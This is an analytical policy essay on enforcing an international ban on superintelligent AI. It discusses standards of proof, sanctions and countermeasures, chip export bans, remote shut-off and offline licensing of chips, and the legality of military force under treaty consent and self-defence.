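Iraq shows the risk of relying on national intelligence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Part of it concerned aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for artillery rockets.

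UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, citing older UN resolutions as their legal basis. Their search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2005 an American presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about these weapons.

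The evidence had seemed credible to many officials, including some in governments that opposed the war. Iraq contributed to the mistake by secretly destroying many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. It could not prove that they were gone, and analysts took the gaps in the records as signs of concealment. The inspectors came closer to the truth, but the governments that wanted to act had no obligation to wait for them.

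An AI agreement would probably rely on national intelligence even more, at least for hidden sites. The MIRI draft calls the parties' own information gathering a key source and does not give the technical body an intelligence service. States without satellites may object to this. The Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV* reports that some argued during the test-ban negotiations that intelligence collected by individual states should not be grounds for an inspection, because better-equipped states would use it in a discriminatory way. The final treaty allowed it. That seems right for inspections, because inspectors can check whether the intelligence is correct, but a mistake that leads to a missile strike can't be corrected this way.

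### How much proof force should require

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be before acting. The MIRI draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for military action. It defines neither phrase, so a government could reasonably read them as setting much the same standard for both. Article XI sets no standard for the Council's findings.

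The draft also keeps the September version's presumption that an unauthorised run above the training limits is aimed at ASI. This presumption would apply to a company that exceeded the limit through an accounting error, and the clause mentions no opportunity to rebut it. The IAEA also shifts the burden to a state that has failed to declare nuclear material, but according to Carlson, the Board must give that state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it and should seriously investigate a reasonable explanation.

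Carlson writes that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. The IAEA's Board may also act when the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The negotiators of the IAEA's model agreement accepted this because inspectors are unlikely to find a bomb. A state that refuses to cooperate can therefore be in breach whether or not it is hiding anything. This rule is sensible when the Board's next step is to report to the United Nations, but it would be much too weak a basis for using force, because Iraq in 2003 would have met it.

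Those who fear ASI most could reply that waiting for strong proof is reckless. Suppose that an attack does harm *C*, counting both deaths and the risk of war, and prevents harm *B* if the suspicion is true. Attacking then has a positive expected value whenever the probability that the suspicion is true is greater than *C*/*B*. If *B* is a thousand times *C*, a probability just over 0.1% is enough. If *B* is human extinction, almost any rumour would be enough to justify an attack.

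The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out most of what matters to the decision. *B* has to be discounted for the chance that the project would have failed or proved harmless, and that the attack does not stop it. If the target has nuclear weapons, *C* may be enormous. Attacking is also seldom the only alternative to doing nothing. If an inspection could settle the question in two days, the benefit of attacking now is only the reduction in risk over those two days, which is usually small.

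Even good detection methods will often flag innocent sites. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres in the world and one is illegal. If analysts flag the illegal one but also wrongly flag 1% of the others, they have about eleven suspects, each with only about a 9% chance of being the illegal one. That is enough to justify inspecting all eleven, but not bombing any of them.

The standard of proof should therefore rise with the harm that the measure could do. Credible information should be enough for an inspection. Sanctions could follow a finding on the balance of probabilities, since states can lift them if the finding turns out to be wrong. For force, some international lawyers favour "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI agreement could also require somebody other than the attacker to examine the evidence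 first, except where even a day's delay would be too long. That exception would need a narrow definition, since governments that want to attack will claim it.

### Doubts that verification cannot remove

How often enforcers could meet a high standard depends on what they can detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification of AI agreements into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the arithmetic above.

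| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Mostly detectable by satellite, unless its owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | Allowed without monitoring under the MIRI draft |

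A site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month while looking like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that on the order of a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Their threshold for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. They do not discuss what should trigger a response once somebody finds a site.

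The failure to find a secret project is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A nervous government might even treat missing information as a sign of guilt, as analysts did with Iraq's missing records. A high standard of proof guards against this mistake but lets some well-hidden projects continue. Lowering the standard would do little to stop those projects, because a government cannot attack a site it has not located.

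When monitors already know about a site, they may still doubt what its chips are doing. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might want to see network traffic and the training workload itself, which could also reveal how a leading company organises its work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. AI tools increase this risk because they can extract more secrets from the same records, including records collected years earlier.

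An innocent government may therefore have good reasons to refuse an inspection, which makes refusal weaker evidence of guilt. The agreement could still treat the refusal as a breach and impose sanctions, without presuming that the site is part of an ASI project. The article suggests "filterability", which means that monitoring systems would separate the fact that proves compliance from everything else. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected and kept. The article concedes that whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture.

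Even with better technology, governments will have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most. The article also outlines a hypothetical American-Chinese AI agreement in which both sides settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Such an agreement could specify, for example, how many days of refused access amount to a breach, which is easier to negotiate before either side is under suspicion.

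## Sanctions, trade restrictions and remote shut-off of chips

Most measures states could take against a violator involve no force. They could stop selling it chips, freeze its assets, refuse visas to its officials, shut its companies out of their markets or, if engineers had prepared the hardware, switch off its chips from abroad. The MIRI draft would normally require such steps before an attack, but it contains little about their legal basis, which depends mainly on whether a measure breaks a commitment that the state taking it has made to the target.

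### Unfriendly acts, countermeasures and UN sanctions

A state can take unfriendly measures that break no law, which lawyers call retorsion. It can end voluntary aid, reduce diplomatic contacts or, in most cases, refuse a visa. Because it has no legal obligation to the target in these matters, it needs no proof of a violation. Visa bans are the easiest measure to adopt and probably the weakest, since people working at a secret data centre may not plan to travel. Freezing the bank accounts of a company or its executives does more harm, but only if they keep money where the state can freeze it.

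Other measures do breach international obligations. A government that grounds another country's airline may violate an aviation treaty, and one that freezes a foreign central bank's reserves may violate that state's immunity. Such an act can still be lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act by which a state responds to another state's breach. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its Articles on State Responsibility. The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). They are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of the text as existing law.

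Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, announce the planned measure and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if delay would let the violator move its assets. The measure must aim to bring about compliance, not to punish the violator, so it must be reversible as far as possible and end when the violator complies. It may not involve force or infringe fundamental human rights.

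A countermeasure must also be proportionate, which depends on the rights and principles at stake as well as the losses. In 1978 a tribunal accepted an American ban on Air France flights to Los Angeles, after France had stopped an American airline from changing aircraft in London. The ban was the harsher measure, but the tribunal also considered the principle in dispute. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, the International Court of Justice found the response disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. In an AI dispute, a pause in promised chip deliveries would probably be proportionate, but permanently disabling a country's chips might not be.

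If a state takes countermeasures against another state that turns out to have complied, the International Law Commission considers an honest mistake no defence. The MIRI draft is more lenient about force, because it permits an attack based on "credible evidence", even if that evidence later proves wrong. A party could therefore be liable for stopping chip deliveries by mistake but not, at least under the agreement, for bombing a data centre by mistake.

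The UN Security Council can order sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter even if no state has breached a treaty. These sanctions bind every UN member and override conflicting obligations, so a government could not cite a trade agreement as a reason to keep selling chips.

### States that are not directly injured

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures against a country that breaks an AI agreement. Uruguay, which has no AI industry, might therefore have no clear right to suspend an aviation treaty with the violator. Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, other states may demand that a violator stop if the obligation it broke protects a collective interest of the treaty's members or is owed to the whole international community. Article 54 adds that these states may take "lawful measures". The Commission chose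 that phrase because its members could not agree that such measures include countermeasures.

The Commission found few precedents, and the governments involved had not always been sure that their actions were legal. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the twelve months' notice that their aviation treaty required before ending flights, but then stopped them immediately, arguing that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice. Yugoslavia called the measure unlawful. States have taken such measures more often since then. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although they had not been attacked themselves. They rarely explained the legal basis for doing so, and the law is therefore still unsettled.

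Uruguay might not need to rely on Article 54. Article 42 also treats a state as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, where one party's cheating removes the reason for everyone else's restraint. A ban on ASI would very likely be of this kind, in which case every party could take countermeasures in its own right.

A state that never joined the agreement cannot breach it, so members could take countermeasures against that state only if it had violated some other rule. Otherwise, they would be limited to unfriendly but lawful acts and any measures the Security Council ordered. This is a large gap in an agreement meant to stop ASI "anywhere on earth".

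### Losing the benefits of a treaty

A treaty can also take away the advantages of membership, as Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The convention's Executive Council first asks a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state fails to, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights on the Council's recommendation. If the banned activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures. It must refer particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

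Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first used their power to suspend a member's rights in 2021, against Syria. In April 2020 the convention's investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved, but Syria did not do so. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. Syria remained bound by all its obligations under the convention.

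The suspension came four years after the attacks and did not bring the Assad government into compliance. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024. The suspension was still useful as a formal judgement that Russia could not veto, but losing a vote is a minor penalty for a government that has already used nerve gas on its own people.

The MIRI draft could not copy this loss of voting rights, because it gives ordinary parties no assembly to vote in. Their main benefit would be access to chips. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, and parties may keep using their existing chips under supervision. Losing this access would hurt a modern economy far more than losing a vote.

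### Export bans

Article VI of the MIRI draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. Parties would also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could cut off this access too.

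The ban would work because few companies can make the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors. A country cut off from these suppliers could not replace them quickly, although China has its own supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips.

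Trade law is probably only a minor complication. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export bans between members, with an exception for essential security interests during war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that panels may review whether such an emergency exists. Governments that had signed a treaty calling ASI a threat to all people would have a good argument that there is one.

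Export bans don't affect the chips a violator already owns, which typically last a few years. The bans also become easier to evade as AI training gets more efficient and needs fewer chips. If a project needs 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, it has to divert only one in 20,000 of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, rather than one in 2,000.

### Market access, certification and fines

Governments can also put conditions on what companies sell in their countries. This is ordinary domestic regulation and requires no finding against another state, as long as the rules do not discriminate unfairly between trading partners. LaForge and Orr propose using this power to make entry to middle powers' markets depend on safety tests, according to a summary by PYMNTS.

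Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission may also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trained a dangerous model and never sold it in Europe might therefore avoid the fine.

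The standards body that Trager (2026) proposed would pressure governments. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chains run through countries that regulate AI poorly, and refuse to send those countries chips, cloud services or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Being able to withhold these supplies would give medium-sized countries more leverage over the United States and China than they would have as customers alone, though both could retaliate.

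Trager thinks governments could set the body up within months. The G7 created his main model, the Financial Action Task Force, with a short paragraph in its 1989 summit declaration, and it has since grown from 16 members to 40. Banks often avoid the countries on its lists because mishandling a risky client could cost them billions in fines. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and Reuel, 2023) described an earlier version of the plan and suggested that a state might have to impose the trade restrictions itself to be certified. A government that wanted to keep trading with members would then have to restrict its trade with non-members.

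The body would judge laws, which are public and easy to check. It could get some evidence of what happens in practice from companies that supply computing power and from developers that agree to share information. It would still have trouble with a government that passed excellent laws and ran a secret project that broke them. The approach looks much more promising for ordinary commercial AI, where the problem is usually a missing or weak law.

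### Snapback

Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal with Iran, in effect let individual states restore UN sanctions without being blocked by a veto. It lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, but any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

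The resolution left some doubt about who could invoke snapback. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September. Russia and China refused to accept this, arguing that the notice was invalid because the three European governments had themselves broken the deal and skipped its procedure for disputes. On 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 had been due to expire, they joined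 Iran in declaring the resolution terminated.

Snapback removed the veto over restoring sanctions, but states still had to enforce them. China buys most of the oil that Iran exports, so its refusal matters a great deal. An AI agreement could copy the mechanism by writing sanctions into the text and suspending them for as long as a party complied. The United States and China would each have to let the other trigger sanctions, and each could still ignore them. The delay would also need to be much shorter than 30 days, since a large cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit within days.

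### How well sanctions have worked

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars and officials led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, studied UN sanctions aimed at particular people, organisations or goods. It divided 23 sanctions regimes since 1991 into 63 episodes. It scored each episode's outcome and how much the sanctions had contributed to it, and counted a success only when both scores were high enough. Sanctions meant to change the target's behaviour succeeded in about 10% of episodes, compared with a little over a quarter for those meant to restrict what it could do or to signal disapproval. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the scores are expert judgements and nearly all the episodes also involved negotiations or other pressure.

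For AI, the figure for restricting the target is more relevant, because a chip embargo could succeed without changing the violator's mind, as long as it made the project too small or too slow.

In "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that studies of this kind miss the main effect of sanctions, which is to deter governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Laws passed in the late 1970s made American sanctions against new programmes much more likely, and Miller's statistical analysis suggests that this threat deterred governments that depended on the United States. Those that went ahead mostly had little American trade or support to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

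This selection effect could be large. Suppose 20 governments consider a weapons programme, the threat of sanctions deters 16, and the other four carry on despite being sanctioned. Sanctions then fail in every case where they are imposed, although the threat of them prevented 16 programmes.

Miller's argument is encouraging for an agreement that the United States and China both support, because most countries depend on at least one of them for chips, cloud services or trade. It gives little reason to think that sanctions would work against either of those two countries. It also depends on governments believing that sanctions will follow a violation. That belief was easier to establish when an American law required sanctions than it would be if a council had to agree on them by consensus.

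### Remote shut-off

Hardware controls could act on the chips directly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare these controls to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker, whereas fines and seizures are like collecting unpaid tax afterwards.

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists "remote deactivation capabilities" among the methods for monitoring chips. The Executive Council could use them to disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", so a broken sensor or a dispute over access might be enough, even without a violation. The technical body would decide whether to adopt this method. As with other Council decisions, the United States and China could each veto a shut-off of their own chips. A separate paragraph would require the owner to power down the hardware if the technical body thought its monitoring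 was inadequate, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. The main difference is that a chip with offline licensing stops working if nobody renews its license, while a chip with a kill switch keeps working until someone shuts it off.

| Design | What stops the chips | If the outside authority does nothing |
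|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A command from the authority | They keep running |
| Offline licensing | The licence runs out | They stop |
| Built-in cap | The hardware detects that a limit has been passed | They run up to the limit |
| Supervised power-off | The owner cuts the power and inspectors check | They stay off |

An offline licence is a small file that lets a particular chip do a fixed amount of work. The authority signs the file with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the licence. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it stops until somebody loads a new licence. Owners can defeat a simple kill switch by disconnecting the chip from the network so that the command never arrives, but a disconnected chip that needs a licence will still stop when its allowance runs out.

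Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a form of shared control in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Without something like this, he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends heavily on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose five states hold keys and each has a 2% chance in any month of wrongly refusing to sign. If a licence needs all five signatures, the monthly chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. If it needs only three, at least three states must refuse, and the chance falls below one in 10,000. But a violator that held one of the keys could then keep its chips running with the help of just two allies. Real governments would also not err independently. In a crisis,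 allies would probably refuse together, which would make wrongful shutdowns under the three-signature rule more likely than calculated here.

A shut-off could take effect within minutes or, with licences, when the current allowance ran out. It would need no troops and put nobody at risk from missiles. It would also be legally simpler, because the target would have agreed to it in advance. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lists both consent and countermeasures among the grounds that can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. If a state withdrew its consent when it left the agreement, the switch would still work, but the other states would need a different justification for using it. A countermeasure would be easier to defend if they withheld a renewable licence than if they permanently destroyed the chip.

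A mistaken remote shut-off would spread as fast as a justified one. Anyone who stole the shut-off keys, or a government that gained control of the body holding them, could disable another country's data centres or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. The chips that train models also run them, so hospitals, banks and emergency services that used AI could lose it without warning. Armed forces would have strong reasons to keep their chips outside the system, which would weaken it for the uses that worry rivals most.

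The technology for remote shut-off is also not ready. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass the security on current chips. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state acting covertly, and they hope engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years. Hidden chips would escape the retrofit, so remote shut-off would be least useful against secret projects, which are the main ones an agreement would need to stop.

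### The American export order of June 2026

A national export restriction has already cut off domestic users as well as foreign ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by withdrawing both models for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

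No other government had a say, although customers worldwide lost the service. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and outsiders could not tell whether the order was a reasonable response to a real danger. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the department relied on export law, and software that a foreigner uses on an American server arguably never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

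Rasser wants the United States to replace such orders with a fixed procedure: an emergency review within 72 hours, a temporary order if the threat is credible, and then a written decision within 30 days based on independent checks. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A treaty that allowed remote shut-off could adopt the same rule, but with offline licensing the designers would have to build the rule into the system. Otherwise the chips would stay off after the order lapsed, until the key-holders agreed to sign again.

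## Whether a treaty can itself authorise force

A treaty can probably make force lawful against a party that still consents when the operation happens. Advance consent is less certain. A government that fits its chips with a remote shut-off has agreed in advance to having them disabled, but it is much less clear that a government can consent in advance to an air strike. A treaty cannot create a right to attack states that never joined it, because they have not consented. Force against them would require either Security Council authorisation or a genuine case of self-defence. Article XII of the MIRI draft nevertheless gives the same permission against parties and non-parties.

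### Force against a party that agreed beforehand

Consent can make military action lawful. French troops fighting jihadist groups in Mali in 2013 did not violate Mali's sovereignty, because the Malian government had asked them to come. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, consent must be valid and covers only acts within its limits. Parties to the MIRI draft would consent to Protective Actions that are necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence. Their consent would not cover an attack by another party that was based on a rumour, or one that flattened a city district to destroy a single server hall.

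States agreed to something like this in the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of Cyprus's independence and constitution. The three had to consult each other if anyone broke the treaty. If they could not agree on a joint response, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty had created. On 15 July 1974, Greek officers of the Cypriot National Guard, acting for the military government in Athens, overthrew the president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey asked Britain to act with it, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed in Cyprus on 20 July.

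The clause does not mention military force, and Cyprus had long denied that "action" could include it. On the day of the landing, the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. It never restored the 1960 constitution, and its troops are still there. Turkey had at least an arguable case in July, but the August offensive is very hard to reconcile with the treaty's stated aim. Like the Cyprus clause, Article XII restricts the purpose of an operation but lets a single state judge whether its own operation complies.

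African governments have written clearer clauses. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembly of heads of state decides to do so. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of up to 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit it. Burundi refused, and the assembly sent a delegation instead.

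A 1999 protocol of the West African bloc ECOWAS allows it to intervene when, for example, soldiers overthrow an elected government. Its troops entered The Gambia in January 2017 after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept an election defeat, but the winner, Adama Barrow, had asked for help. After the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS threatened force but sent no troops when the new rulers defied it. Neither organisation has yet used force based on treaty consent alone.

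Lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can itself authorise force. In "Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?" (1995), the law professor David Wippman argued that a state can validly consent by treaty to a future intervention, and that a later government's objection does not always cancel that consent. He was mainly concerned with divided societies, where outside guarantors might protect a minority against a government that wanted to abandon a power-sharing settlement. If that government could withdraw consent, the guarantee would fail when the minority needed it. An AI agreement would have the same problem, because the party with the most reason to withdraw consent would be the one caught breaking the agreement.

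The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, took the opposite view in its 2011 Rhodes resolution on military assistance. Under the resolution, even a state that has consented by treaty must make a fresh request in each case, and it may withdraw its consent at any time, whatever the treaty provides. The resolution is not binding, and it deals with help for a government facing unrest at home. But its rule would make Article XII unworkable, because a government secretly building ASI would not ask other states to bomb the data centre.

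A 2005 judgment of the International Court of Justice gives the Institut some support. Congo had allowed Ugandan troops to operate in the east of the country, and the two governments had signed a protocol on border security. The Court held that Congo could withdraw its consent without formalities and had done so by August 1998, after which the Ugandan operations were unlawful. But it found that Congo had given its consent before the protocol was signed, so the judgment does not settle whether consent given in a treaty with a notice period can be withdrawn in the same way.

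Suppose a party to the MIRI draft withdraws its consent to force after bombers have been sent to attack it. On Wippman's argument the attack might still be lawful, since Article XV requires twelve months' notice. On the Institut's view it would be unlawful, even though the target would be breaking the basic rule, on which Salmon (2011) comments in *1969 Vienna Convention*, that a treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it". Breaking a promise to accept force does not amount to accepting it, and countermeasures, the ordinary remedy for a broken promise, may not involve force. The Institut's view is probably closer to what a court would decide.

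A state that has completed its withdrawal could also argue that its consent has ended. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, withdrawal releases a state from future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article XV seems to provide otherwise, because it keeps the departed state exposed to Protective Actions. But the same sentence calls that state a non-party, which suggests that its consent ended with its membership. The drafters could add a clause stating that consent survives withdrawal, but a court that followed the Institut would disregard that too.

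Consent would work best against a private group. If a company hid a cluster in a country whose government wanted to remove it but lacked the means, that government could invite other states to destroy it, even without an AI agreement.

### States outside the agreement

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. A limit on training runs could become customary law if governments generally followed it because they believed the law required it. Customary law binds even states that never signed the treaty, but it usually takes years to form, and a state that objected consistently from the start could claim an exemption.

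The UN Charter also limits what the parties can agree among themselves, because Article 103 makes a member's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. Article XII permits attacks but does not require them, so a party could comply with both texts by not attacking. If it did attack, the permission would not excuse a breach of the Charter's ban on force. Article 103 would matter more for the promise not to punish another party's Protective Action, because any sanctions the Security Council ordered against the attacker would override that promise.

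The coalition would gain nothing by describing itself as a regional organisation, because Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. In its 2005 Ezulwini Consensus, the African Union argued for loosening this rule so that the Council could approve urgent operations after the fact, but that would still leave the decision with the Council.

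The whole agreement could be void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, which invalidates a treaty that conflicts, when states conclude it, with a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty may override. In 1966 the International Law Commission gave a treaty contemplating an unlawful use of force as an example, and in 2022 it included the prohibition of aggression in a list of such norms. Lawyers disagree about whether every unlawful use of force violates a peremptory norm or only aggression does. A petition by international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog quotes a statement that puts Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran in this category.

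Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a conflict with a peremptory norm voids the whole treaty, not only the offending clause. A court that read Article XII as permitting aggression against non-parties would therefore have to treat the training limits, inspections and chip tracking as void too. A provision that Article XII permits nothing the Charter forbids would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the authority Article XII appears to give against non-parties.

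### The rules of self-defence

Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence. Article XII of their proposed agreement cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of ASI threats may require "pre-emptive actions". The parties can adopt that reading among themselves but cannot impose it on a state that rejects it.

The condition in Article 51, "if an armed attack occurs", is narrow. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice limited armed attacks to the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border could qualify, but supplying rebels with weapons did not. Read literally, Article 51 also requires the attack to have begun. The American judge Stephen Schwebel dissented, and Karnavas's *The Israeli Strike on Iran* quotes his view that Article 51 did not eliminate the older customary right of self-defence.

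Lawyers usually trace the customary right of self-defence to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* treats this formula as the basis for anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not started. Any act of self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful means have failed or are unavailable, and proportionate to the threat.

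The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions on self-defence, according to Middle East Eye. Some lawyers allow it only after an attack has occurred, and others also allow it against an imminent attack. A third group would allow preventive force against threats further in the future, especially threats to a state's existence, but Milanovic says most international lawyers regard this as "legally untenable".

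A panel of sixteen senior figures, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan convened after the invasion of Iraq, drew the same distinction in 2004. It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is more distant, such as another state acquiring the capacity to make nuclear weapons with apparently hostile intent, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that if one state may attack preventively, all may. A secret AI project looks much more like the panel's nuclear example than like an imminent attack.

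### How states judged the attacks on Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would spread radioactive fallout over the city. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the American position at the time, which was that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not in itself a sufficient basis for force.

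Osirak is an awkward precedent for Article XII. Israel argued that it had to strike before the opportunity passed, which closely resembles the argument for striking an ASI project before it succeeds. The Security Council, including the United States, was not persuaded.

Governments reacted less clearly to the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that his country's attack was a "preventative strike", according to *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*. Most lawyers reject that justification. The United States, France and Germany nevertheless reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, as an essay in Just Security noted.

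Most of the lawyers who wrote about the attacks were more critical. Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal", and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) described both the Israeli and American strikes as manifest violations of the Charter. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published by a centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, rejected the self-defence claim but considered whether the aim of stopping weapons of mass destruction might justify the strikes in some other way or reduce responsibility for them.

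Some commentators disagreed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended the Israeli operation as a lawful response to an imminent attack. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra said that legality depended on whether Iran was assembling a nuclear weapon at that moment, in which case this might have been the "last window" to stop it. Outsiders could not settle this because the justification relied heavily on Israeli intelligence that remained secret.

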